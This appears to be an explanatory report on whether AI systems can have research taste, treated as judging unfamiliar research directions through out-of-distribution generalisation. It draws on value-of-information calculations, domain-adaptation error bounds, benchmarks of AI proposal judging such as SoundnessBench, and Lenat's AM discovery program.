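# Research taste in AI systems as generalisation to unfamiliar situations

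## What are research taste and out-of-distribution generalisation?

Research taste is the ability to judge which research directions, experiments and interpretations are promising before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a language model answers questions about long documents less accurately than questions about short ones. She could train a small model on more long documents, move the relevant sentence around the text to see whether accuracy changes with its position, or look inside the model for the components that carry information from the start of a document to the end. She has enough compute for only one of these experiments. Nobody has run any of them, so she can't look up the results, and a poor choice may waste a month. An experienced researcher will tend to choose better than a beginner who has the same facts, and people usually call that difference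 taste.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Richard Hamming in 1986. It now matters in practice because AI agents, language models that work through long tasks with tools, can search the literature, write the code, run the experiments and draft the report. Progress has been slower on choosing what to do. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which looked at agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

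### Broad and narrow definitions

Definitions of research taste differ mainly in how many decisions they cover. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of what to read. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge which untested ideas deserve pursuit, an ability journal editors and funders exercise daily. By that definition, a person can have taste in a field without running experiments in it.

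The broadest definition in common use comes from Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. He uses "taste" to cover every open-ended decision in a project where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. These decisions include which problem to choose, whether an odd result is an insight or an artefact, when to drop a line of work, and which finding to put at the centre of the paper. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in AI, uses the word more narrowly, for a learned feel for the value of information, meaning how much a result is likely to improve one's later decisions. In the opening example, a researcher with taste in Sourbut's sense would choose the experiment that would most change what she does next. That might be moving the sentence around, if doing so takes little effort and either result would make one of the other two experiments pointless.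 Nanda's definition covers that choice and also her later decision about whether to investigate when accuracy collapses at one strange position in the text.

The narrow version has the advantage of describing a quantity that one could in principle estimate. The broad version is closer to how researchers talk. Nanda's reason for it is that he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one kind of decision often helps with the others. If he is right, a system might learn some of its taste from decisions that are easy to score. The definition at the start of this section lies between the two. It covers directions, experiments and interpretations, but not how to write them up.

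Research decisions also differ in scale. *TastyBench*, an early attempt at a benchmark, separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to work on it). A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months or years to find out whether a project was a good choice. Anyone training a system on past decisions will find far more examples of tactical decisions than strategic ones.

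### Proposing, choosing and refining

Researchers seldom start with three experiments to choose from. Somebody has to think of the experiments, and the best one usually needs work before it is worth running. Taste therefore involves proposing directions, choosing among them, and refining a proposal. In the example, refining might mean noticing that moving a sentence also changes which sentences are next to it, and adding a control for that.

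A system can have one of these abilities without the others. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose cheap follow-up experiments in sets of five, then rank the experiments within each set. A separate agent attempted every experiment. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, a respectable share. The models were less convincing at choosing among their proposals. Their first choices matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than picking the experiment the model had written down first.

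Zhong and colleagues compared proposals by language models with the papers that human researchers went on to publish, and found that the two overlapped far more on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and research plans. A model can therefore arrive at a sensible direction and still fail to turn it into something a researcher would do. Other tests don't require models to propose anything. In *TASTE*, for example, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ask models which of two finished proposals is better. A good score on such a test is evidence that a model can choose between proposals, but little evidence that it can do the other parts of research.

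### What taste is distinct from

Engineering skill is easy to mistake for research taste, because a well-chosen experiment with a bug and a badly chosen experiment can both produce useless results. Jaffe and Sherburn separate the two by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in general terms. A second model, the Coder, which stays the same for every Researcher, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code, and its computer blocks any command that could run an experiment. Human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits. This setup removes most of the effect of programming ability from the comparison, although knowing what is easy to build probably still helps a Researcher decide what to ask for.

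Long deliberation is harder to separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines test-time compute as extra computation that a model uses after training to answer a specific query. The model might draft many answers, reason at greater length, or search through partial solutions and check them. A simple formula from the same text shows what this can buy. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

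1 − (1 − p)^K.

If one research proposal in ten is worth running, a model that writes 20 independent proposals has about an 88% chance of including a good one. But someone still has to pick it out, and a random pick is still good only one time in ten. In mathematics or programming, a checker can often do the picking, but a research proposal is hard to check this way because the real check is the experiment the researcher is deciding whether to run. More deliberation can produce more proposals and expose flaws in them, but choosing between them eventually requires taste, which is the judgment of which plan looks better.

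Tests rarely separate taste from deliberation. Jaffe and Sherburn do not count the Researcher's own thinking against its computing budget, and they ran nearly all the reasoning models at their highest reasoning setting. So their scores measure taste and deliberation together, but not engineering.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

A machine-learning system's training distribution is the range of cases its training examples came from, along with how often each case occurs. In a lecture at MIT, Sara Beery gives the example of a model that learned from street scenes in Cambridge and then has to work in another season. A new picture of a Cambridge street on an ordinary dry day is in-distribution because the model has seen many pictures like it. When snow covers the ground, the pictures differ systematically from the training examples, and the model starts to fail. Those pictures are out-of-distribution,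 and out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on them anyway.

Put formally, let X stand for the input (the picture) and Y for the correct answer (what is in it). Standard theory assumes that the training cases and the later test cases are independent draws from one joint distribution P(X, Y). The out-of-distribution problem begins, in the definition that *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives, when

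P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y).

The inequality can hold because the inputs have changed, as with snow, or because the same input now has a different correct answer. It allows a change of any size, but the survey points out that no model can generalise to a test distribution that is nothing like the training distribution. Anyone who claims that a system generalises therefore needs to say what stays the same.

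The two-way split is also coarse because it leaves out how far a case lies from the training examples, an objection raised in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former modeller of brain function. For example, a street with a dusting of frost is a milder test than one under a metre of snow. People have trouble with distant cases too. According to *How do we generalize?* (2021), a review of generalisation in humans and machines, people and other primates find it hard to extend what they have learned to a new region of stimuli unless they can rely on explicit rules. Another way to generalise is to apply a known structure of relations to new material.

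It is often difficult to say what counts as unfamiliar to a large language model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that these models go through several stages of training, each with its own data, and that developers disclose only part of that data. A programming request in an odd format may resemble plenty of text from the first stage but nothing from the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. Researchers who want cases that a model has not seen tend to select them by date. Zhong and colleagues used papers from 2026 as their reference, but only two of their six models finished training before that year. Even a paper published after a model's training ended may not be unfamiliar to it, since new papers can closely resemble earlier ones.

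### Three ways to cope with an unfamiliar case

Suppose the street model now encounters snow. If it learned that cars have wheels and windscreens, it may recognise a car with snow on its roof. This report calls that "classical generalisation", where a trained system applies what it already learned to new cases without further training on data from those cases. The phrase has another meaning in learning theory. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) uses it for the older practice of looking only at a model's average error on test data.

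A second way is to learn from examples in the context, the material a model receives along with its question. Someone shows the model a few snowy pictures with the correct labels and then asks about a new one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes how a network can often infer the rule behind such examples and apply it without changing its parameters, the internal numbers set during training.

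The third way is further training, in which engineers collect snowy pictures and use them to change the model's parameters. They may update all the parameters or, as *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) explains, freeze the model and learn only a small update, which uses fewer computing resources.

How well a language model generalises from the same information can depend on whether it is trained on that information or given it in context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences about invented celebrities, some of which always gave the name before the description. A model trained further on these sentences scored near zero when it had to give the name from the description. When the researchers instead put the whole set in the model's context, it answered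 nearly all of these questions correctly. The advantage was smaller on other tests and almost vanished for categories about which the data contained only one fact.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model's context can hold new information but cannot supply new ways of thinking, which need lasting changes to the parameters. The essay imagines placing a textbook for a wholly new science in the context of a model with no previous exposure to the subject, and predicts that the model could not criticise the science or build on it. Several commenters on the essay dispute the reasoning behind this prediction.

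A model judging an experiment always has to read a description of it, but the description alone does not make the judgment a case of in-context learning rather than classical generalisation. Including results from the same new line of work would make it one, because they show the model how similar experiments turned out. Thinking for longer adds no such results, so it is compatible with classical generalisation, though it makes it harder to tell how much of a good judgment came from what the model had already learned.

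### The thesis and the rival view

In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) asks whether the weakness of machine-learning models outside their training distribution also limits AI research agents. This report examines an optimistic answer for research taste, one that concerns classical generalisation.

The thesis is that an AI system could judge unfamiliar research directions well by applying what it has already learned, without first training on results from those directions. The proposed modular approach is to train simpler proxy skills, such as predicting an experiment's result, on existing data and combine them to judge directions that none of the data contain.

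The rival view is that taste is specific to a field and a time, and that a system acquires it by seeing how new experiments turn out. Taste becomes less accurate as the research frontier moves (Sourbut compares it to capital that depreciates), so a system has to keep relearning it from new results.

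## Is judging a research direction an out-of-distribution prediction?

Whether taste can generalise depends on what a system with taste has to predict. One way to write this down is as a function of two inputs, the current state of knowledge K and a proposal p:

V(K, p) = E[ value of pursuing p | K ].

K covers published results, known failed attempts, and the tools and computing power available. E is the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. If the researcher who wants to know why a model does worse on long documents learns that another lab has already moved the relevant sentence around and seen no change in accuracy, V falls for her proposal to do the same, even though its wording is unchanged.

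The function is incomplete without a definition of value, and existing tests define it differently, so a judge could do well on one and poorly on another. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the better of two ideas is the one that scores higher on a set of benchmarks. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as a sign of long-term impact. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gives a model one research context and two plausible directions, and treats choosing between them as different from forecasting an outcome.

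Tests that only compare pairs of proposals also leave part of V undetermined. In the Bradley–Terry model, the classical statistical model of such comparisons, the probability of preferring one option depends only on the difference between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding any constant to all the scores in a given context leaves every preference probability unchanged. So a judge that learns only from pairs of proposals within the same project may rank them well, but it cannot learn from those comparisons whether even the best one is worth the compute.

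### The value of information

Sourbut's narrow sense of taste, a learned feel for the value of information, gives V a definite form when the proposal is an experiment. Let r be the result, a an action the researcher could take afterwards, and U her payoff. Then

VOI = E_r[ max_a E(U | a, r, K) ] − max_a E(U | a, K).

The first term is her expected value if she sees the result before she acts, and the second is her expected value if she has to act now. The cost of the experiment is subtracted from the difference.

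Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a new training method makes models better at long documents. If she adopts the method for her next large model, she gains 10 if the hypothesis is true and loses 4 if it is false (the units might be weeks of work). If she doesn't adopt it, she gains and loses nothing. Without a test, adopting has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, so adopting the method is slightly better than not adopting it.

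Now suppose she can first run a small test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The chance of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis's new probability after each result.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance the hypothesis is then true | Expected value of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.38 | about 0.63 | about 4.84 |
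| Negative | 0.62 | about 0.10 | about −2.65 |

She will adopt the method only after a positive result, so her expected value before running the test is 0.38 × 4.84, or about 1.84. The test is therefore worth 1.84 − 0.2 = 1.64. With a perfect test, she would adopt the method exactly when the hypothesis was true. Her expected value would then be 0.3 × 10 = 3, which makes the perfect test worth 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. If running the small test would reduce her payoff by more than 1.64, she does better to skip it and adopt the method straight away.

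A result has value here only if it could change what she does. A test that is right 51% of the time is worth nothing, because she would adopt the method even after a negative result. The 80% test is also worthless if she starts out 90% sure of the hypothesis, because she would adopt the method whatever the result, or only 5% sure, because she would reject it whatever the result. So the same experiment can be worth running one year and not the next if her confidence in the hypothesis changes.

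The arithmetic is the same in chemistry as in machine learning, but estimating the four numbers that go into it takes taste. Researchers rarely write these numbers down and often couldn't. Sourbut's essay, *You can't skip exploration*, makes a similar division. It describes general principles, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, as somewhat transferable between fields, but argues that only experience in a field teaches a researcher what counts as novel there. Sourbut concedes that experts do contribute to other areas, but almost always after gaining some familiarity with them.

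### New topics and new rules

In the notation for distribution shift, the pair (K, p) is the input X and the value is the correct answer Y. The label "out-of-distribution" doesn't by itself say what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents that learn by trial and error. For such an agent, the label could mean a change in what it observes, in how its environment responds, or in what earns a reward. A common first step, which *DeepLens* (2023) credits to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, is to split the joint distribution into two factors:

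P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X).

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, so the judge meets unfamiliar inputs but the rule that links them to answers still holds. In concept shift, the rule P(Y | X) itself changes. (The names vary. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between inputs and answers, a term that other authors use for changes in the meaningful features of the input.)

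As an example of covariate shift, imagine a judge that learned from experiments on language models and now assesses proposals about robots. The vocabulary, equipment and typical failures are all new. But suppose that in both fields, a cheap experiment that can distinguish between two plausible explanations is worth more than an expensive one that can't. If the judge learned that rule and can recognise such an experiment in robotics, its judgments should carry over.

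Concept shift could occur in a field where improvements on small models have usually shown up on large ones too. A sensible judge in that field learns to favour proposals with good small-scale results. If the field then moves to a new type of model, for which most small-scale gains vanish as the model grows, a proposal with the same kind of evidence deserves a lower score, but the judge will keep scoring it highly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this situation in general terms, as new knowledge becoming available and moving the boundary between labels.

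The kind of shift can depend on what the judge reads. In the worked example, the 80% test is worth 1.64 until another lab publishes a nearly conclusive answer, after which it is worth almost nothing. For a judge that reads only the proposal, this is concept shift, because the same text now has a different value. A judge that also reads the other lab's result has a new input, and the unchanged formula gives the right answer. Some apparent changes of rule are therefore just missing information, and up-to-date reading can fix them without further training. This is harder in the small-model example, because there may be no document showing that the old rule has failed until somebody has trained large models of the new type.

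### A bound on the error in a new domain

Learning theory puts these two sources of trouble into one inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a system that learns from labelled examples in a source domain and then has to classify cases in a target domain. A domain, in their definition, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels them. For taste, the source is past research with known outcomes, the target is the new direction, and the label can be simply "worth pursuing" or "not worth pursuing". If h is the rule that the system has learned, from a class H of rules that it could have learned, then

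ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The left-hand side is the target error, the share of new proposals that the system misjudges. The source error ε_S(h) is its error on past research. If the system can't tell good past proposals from bad ones, this error is high even without a distribution shift, and more or better data on past research can help reduce it.

The distance d measures the difference between old and new cases using the rules in H. Half of d is the largest change, from old cases to new ones, in how often two of these rules disagree. Suppose one rule favours experiments that separate two explanations and another favours experiments with a careful baseline. Past researchers usually did both or neither, so the rules disagree on only 5% of old proposals. If they disagree on 35% of new ones, half the distance is at least 0.30. The choice between the rules now affects many more proposals,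 but past results gave the system little reason to prefer either.

Estimating this distance doesn't require knowing how the new experiments turned out. For a closely related measure, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the more mistakes it can't avoid, the closer the domains are. Someone studying taste could do the same with old and new proposals. Using a finite sample adds another term to the bound, and that term shrinks as the sample grows.

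The last term, λ, is the combined error of the single best rule for both domains:

λ = min over h in H of [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ].

λ is small if some rule in the class judges both old and new research well, and large if none does. If the source error is 0.10, half the distance is 0.15 and λ is 0.05, the system misjudges at most 30% of new proposals. If λ is 0.40 instead, the ceiling rises to 65%, which isn't a useful guarantee because a coin toss would be wrong only half the time.

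More training on past research can't reduce λ, because λ depends on the two domains and the class of rules, not on which rule the system picked. A richer class might contain a rule that suits both domains, but the system would still have to find it, and the old data may not single it out. For example, a field might have two possible futures with identical proposals, one in which gains on small models still carry over to large models and one in which they don't. A system that has learned only from the past would give each proposal the same verdict in both futures, so whenever the correct verdict differs between them, the system would be wrong in one. It would need information from the new domain to tell which future it is in.

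Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference between the two labelling rules to be small in practice. Their examples make that plausible, since people receive very different email but mostly agree on what is spam, and nouns are nouns in both newspapers and medical reports. The rival view of taste in effect denies that research is like this. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that a large λ can prevent a system from adapting well even when the distance between the inputs is zero. In research, this would mean that new proposals could look exactly like the old ones and deserve different verdicts.

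A stable labelling rule, as in covariate shift, doesn't guarantee success either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that, for systems that see labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, a guarantee also requires similar inputs and an available rule that works in both domains. Giving more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new ones can greatly improve results on one task and badly damage them on another, and it may be impossible to tell from the training data which will happen. So even if the rules of good research were universal, a system might not have good taste in a new field if its training contained too little that resembled that field.

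Reading about a new field before any results exist can still help. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that unlabelled target examples are useful in some settings and can make up most of the data a learner needs. They also proved that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the domain gets larger, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related.

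Results from the new domain have a more direct effect. Suppose engineers train the system to minimise a weighted average of its errors, with weight α on new results and 1 − α on old ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that this average differs from the true target error by at most

(1 − α)(½ d + λ).

At α = 0.5 the penalty for distance and λ is half what it would be with old data alone, and at α = 1 it is zero. But a few new results are a noisy guide, and a research project may take months to produce one. Baig and colleagues say it is uncertain how well taste learned on verifiable research will carry over to research that is hard to verify. The hard-to-verify case is more difficult because even a finished project may not produce a label that anyone trusts, which makes λ hard to estimate as well as to overcome.

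None of this gives a usable error rate for a large language model. The bound is an upper limit on error, so a system may do much better. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that bounds of this family can be valid but numerically loose for very large networks. They are useful here because they separate three reasons a judge might fail, each needing a different remedy.

### Is all new science out-of-distribution?

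There is a quick argument that classical generalisation can't supply research taste. A research question is worth asking only if nobody knows the answer, so the answer can't be in the training data, which makes every research direction out-of-distribution by definition. If models fail outside their training distribution, they must fail at research.

Jeremy Howard, who helped invent large language models and teaches a popular machine-learning course, argued along these lines in a March 2026 podcast interview. The forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* collects excerpts from the interview and a long discussion of them. Howard, who works in research and development, says that several times a day a model goes from "incredibly clever" to failing to grasp basic facts, which he takes as a sign that he has moved outside the training data. He compares this to fitting a curve to a set of points,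 where the curve can go in any direction beyond the last point.

Howard grants that models are good at combining things they have seen. One of his examples is a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in the programming language Rust. A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run. Howard considers Claude's compiler an interpolation between existing compilers and existing Rust code. As evidence, he reports that it repeats an unusual design choice from LLVM, a widely used foundation for compilers. LLVM's creator now regards that choice as a mistake.

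So the dispute depends on how much of research is recombination. One commenter describes a problem whose solution requires five ideas. While only three exist, a researcher has to spot them, work out how they fit together and invent the other two. Once all five are public, someone only has to notice and combine them, and several groups may do so at almost the same time. The commenter takes simultaneous discoveries as evidence that humans, too, are poor at going far beyond what they have learned. Another commenter argues that most new science is incremental, and compares it to learning a new board game with familiar pieces. Neither offers a count, so "most" is a guess, though a reasonable one. Even if it is right, a system that has the separate parts may not be able to judge an unfamiliar combination of them. Experiments on combining skills are directly relevant to whether it can.

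Other commenters question whether there is any boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases. A research proposal has many features, and any real proposal will fall within the range of past cases on some of them and outside it on others. In that sense nearly everything is extrapolation, including tasks that models do well. Beery similarly notes that in the real world the training distribution never equals the test distribution, because things keep changing. If even a new photograph of a familiar street counts as out-of-distribution, the label can't by itself explain why a model fails at research. One commenter adds that "outside" has no fixed meaning without a larger set for comparison, which could be a slightly wider neighbourhood of the training data or everything a human mind can do.

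The most damaging reply to Howard is that straying outside the distribution can be blamed for any failure afterwards, so it explains nothing unless one could have predicted the failure. The commenter who makes this point finds that missing context is a better predictor. Claude does far better when given the exact problem, the dead ends and why they failed. In terms of V(K, p), the commenter who provides this context is supplying K.

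Another participant insists that the difficulty is real even without a sharp boundary. The example is *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can rewrite the rules by pushing words around. Experience with other games helps, but some of it doesn't transfer straightforwardly, and a player who applies it naively will get stuck. Howard has a similar complaint about design work. When he wants something new, the model offers him a design with the same surface similarity he is trying to get away from. The bound allows a more specific diagnosis than "outside the distribution". The inputs may be close while the rule differs, so the distance is small and λ is large.

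Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, traces this difficulty to the empiricist philosophers. John Locke thought the mind forms general ideas by abstracting from particular experiences. George Berkeley denied that abstract ideas exist, and held that a particular idea of a tree stands for all trees because people recognise what trees have in common. A system could likewise judge a proposal by an abstract rule or by its resemblance to past proposals, and surface resemblance is the more likely of the two to mislead when the rule has changed. David Hume held that people believe the future will resemble the past out of instinct, not reason. For research, this means past results alone can never guarantee a small λ, for a machine or a person.

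Madan also questions the usual assumption that humans generalise well. His opening example is Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines. Sullenberger's only training for water landings was a classroom discussion decades earlier. The landing was new to him, but controlling an aircraft and bringing it down gently were not, so it is hard to say how far outside his experience he was. Madan argues that the diversity of the training data strongly affects how well a system copes with new cases, alongside its architecture and the amount of data. If that holds for research, experience of many fields may prepare a judge for a new one better than a larger number of cases from a single field.

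The claim that all research is out-of-distribution is therefore true but not very informative. It is more useful to ask how far a direction is from past work and whether the rules that made past work valuable still apply. Classical generalisation can plausibly work for small steps that recombine familiar methods. It is much less likely to work when there is a change in what makes an experiment informative, and the rival view is most plausible when such changes are frequent because the research frontier is moving.

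### Observations that would count against the framing

Treating taste as prediction under distribution shift explains some puzzling facts. A judge can do well on unseen old papers but fail on new ones, because d and λ affect only the second test. More data on past research can stop improving its judgement. An expert who moves to another field can design sensible experiments immediately but still misjudge which ones matter there.

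But the framing would be as empty as Howard's critics say if anyone could invoke d or λ to explain every failure after the fact. The bound is a theorem, so experiments can't refute it, but they can refute the claim that d and λ, as researchers measure them, account for the failures of taste. The distance is easier to test because researchers can measure it before any results arrive. If a judge erred no more often on distant proposals than on equally difficult close ones, distance would not be what makes taste hard. If the judge did just as badly on familiar research, the problem would be the source error rather than generalisation. Zhong and colleagues found that expert reviewers rate AI proposals lowest when no human paper shares their ideas, which fits an effect of distance, but this finding concerns proposing directions rather than judging them.

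Researchers can estimate λ only after results are in, by looking for one rule that fits both the old and the new outcomes. If they find one, λ is small, and a judge with a low source error should have done well on new proposals that were close to the old ones. If the judge failed on those proposals anyway, the distance measure must have missed a feature that mattered. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* reports that its trained judge carries over to later years and unseen fields, which suggests that λ is fairly small when value means citations. This result doesn't establish whether λ is small for other kinds of value, such as how informative an experiment is.

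An easier test would follow a commenter in the forum discussion, who recommends studying the smallest possible departures from the training data and cites Melanie Mitchell's work on letter puzzles with an altered alphabet. For taste, one could describe the same experiment twice and change a single fact in K, such as whether another lab has already answered the question. The formula for value of information gives the amount by which the estimate should fall. A judge whose scores stayed the same would be responding to the proposal alone, and its good results on other tests would be poor evidence that it can estimate V(K, p).

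## Which simpler skills could stand in for research taste?

No archive records V(K, p), the expected value of a research proposal before anyone pursued it. But archives do hold related data, such as experimental results, referees' scores and citation counts, and a system could learn to predict any of these. Each such prediction would be a proxy skill, a simpler ability whose output tends to correlate with the value of a research direction. Seven candidate proxy skills cover most of the questions a researcher might ask before committing compute.

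| Skill | Input | Output | Existing training data | How to check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a result | An experiment's description | The likely result, with probabilities | Papers, code and logs of past experiments | Run the experiment |
| Spotting an unsound design | A hypothesis and a plan to test it | Sound or unsound, and why | Referees' soundness scores and comments | Ask experts, or plant a known flaw |
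| Recognising novelty | A proposal and the literature | The closest earlier work, and how close it is | Dated papers and their citations | Search the literature |
| Estimating cost and feasibility | A plan and the available equipment | Time, money and chance of completion | Computing logs, budgets and project records | Compare with the actual cost |
| Noticing anomalies | Results and prior expectations | The results that need explaining | Experiment logs, replications and corrections | Repeat the measurement |
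| Estimating how much would be learned | An experiment and current beliefs | The expected change in beliefs | Forecasts from before and after a result | Compare beliefs before and after |
| Predicting experts' reception | A proposal or a finished result | A rating, citation count or selection | Reviews, citations and curated lists | Ask experts, or wait for citations |

### How the proxies mislead

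Predicting results is the easiest of these skills to check, and several groups have built models for it, including one that picks the better of two published ideas. Such predictions mislead when someone treats a likely success as a valuable experiment. In Kanke's study, each agent set a threshold in advance and forecast whether its result would pass. Four times, agents proposed to test whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. But the three results with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, while the fourth, with a threshold of 8, failed. A system that favoured likely passes would have preferred the lower thresholds. It would also have avoided experiments that went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways, because these passed less often, although they were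 sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest.

An obvious idea can be new simply because nobody has tried it yet. Kanke had models list the obvious follow-ups to each paper, and 44% of the agents' proposals matched something on those lists. Most of the matching proposals still counted as new because the papers were only weeks old.

Among proposals that are feasible enough to run, feasibility is a poor guide to value. Kanke's experiments each had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and all but three of the 415 produced a number. Experiments by a small model, GPT-6 Luna, were sound as often as those by the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence, compared with 74% of Sol's. A system that chose the workable experiment that needed the least computing could easily pick one that doesn't answer the question.

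Anomalies mislead when they come from noise or bugs. If accuracy on long documents collapses only when the relevant sentence is at one particular position, the cause may be a formatting error that cuts the sentence in half. Repeating the measurement would expose noise but not this bug, because the same error would occur each time.

Estimating how informative an experiment would be comes closest to Sourbut's definition of taste, but it has the least training data, because researchers seldom write down what they believed beforehand. A system that chooses experiments by how many bits of information they provide can also favour ones that change no decision. In the earlier worked example, the small test was worthless to a researcher who was already 90% sure of the training method, but it would still have reduced her uncertainty by about 0.1 bits on average, from 0.47.

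Expert reception combines many considerations in one number, which makes it attractive but hard to interpret. A paper may get citations because it opened a productive direction or supplied a convenient dataset, or because later authors keep refuting it.

### Telling sound proposals from unsound ones

Checking a design for flaws may be the most useful filter of the seven, because an experiment that doesn't test its hypothesis can't support it, whatever the results. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models check for such flaws. They started from 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose referees score soundness separately. They kept papers whose referees were reasonably confident and largely agreed, labelled those with an average soundness score of at least 3 as sound and those with at most 2 as unsound, and dropped the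 rest. A language model then extracted each paper's proposal in nearly the original wording, without the results, and an automated check compared the extracted claims with the paper. This left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

Twelve models judged the proposals. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Using such a model to filter this collection would raise the share of sound proposals only from 58% to about 63%.

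Ho and colleagues then told the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones also fell, to 36.2%. The gap between the two rates hardly changed (17.8 points before, 16.3 after). So on average, the models approved fewer proposals but got no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Individual models varied a lot. GPT-5.4 had the best balance under the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt, approving 66.4% of sound proposals and 27.8% of unsound ones.

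The referees had seen the results and the models hadn't, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labelled unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% figure based on the referees' labels for the same set. Only one researcher judged each proposal, however, so the study doesn't establish how well a person would do.

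The models can recognise a bad enough design. When the researchers inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Crude flaws are the easiest kind to manufacture for training data, but a model could learn to catch them and still miss the subtle ones in real papers. Looking up related work wasn't enough either, since an evaluator that searched the literature still approved 65.7% of unsound proposals at a strict setting.

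These models are a generation older than the ones Kanke tested, so current ones may do better. But even a model with a perfect score could lack much of research taste, because Ho and colleagues deliberately exclude novelty and impact from soundness. A flawless experiment on a settled question would still count as sound.

### AM: interest as a set of rules

The oldest well-known attempt to program a sense of what is worth exploring used no training data. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics guided by 243 hand-written rules. As Lenat explains in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), AM began with about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as sets, lists and union. Each concept was a record with about 20 slots for information such as examples, generalisations and conjectures, and most were empty at first.

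AM treated filling one slot of one concept as a task, so it started with about 2,000 tasks. It kept them on an agenda with the reasons for doing each one, and put tasks with several good reasons at the top. To carry out a task, AM looked up the rules attached to the concept and to every concept that generalised it. Those rules filled slots, defined new concepts and added tasks to the agenda.

Some rules generated things to study. One set the two inputs of a function equal, which turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. Other rules rated how interesting something was. For example, an operation was rated more interesting if its outputs were the same kind of object as its inputs. Another rule was to study whatever a function sends to an extreme value. For the function that lists a number's divisors, this leads to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which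 have exactly two.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gives a different account of how AM reached the primes, in which AM found that some but not most factorisations consist of two numbers, and a rule about partial overlaps led it to define that group as a new concept. Haase, who partly rebuilt AM, also explains how it reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A rule restricted addition to an interesting subset of numbers, the primes, and AM found that the sums seemed to cover the even numbers.

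In its longest run, which took a couple of hours, AM defined several hundred concepts. Lenat considered about half of them reasonable. AM also found hundreds of relationships between concepts, most of them trivial.

### Why AM ran out of directions

AM made little progress in number theory because it had no rules about numbers. To find any specific advice on twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, it had to go back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to set union. It produced more and more useless definitions, such as numbers that are both odd and even. AM also conjectured that 3, 5 and 7 are the only three primes spaced two apart. A mathematician can prove this quickly, since one of any three such numbers is divisible by 3, but AM had only the pattern. When Lenat added concepts from plane geometry, AM began to flounder in the same way, and only new geometry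 rules could prevent it.

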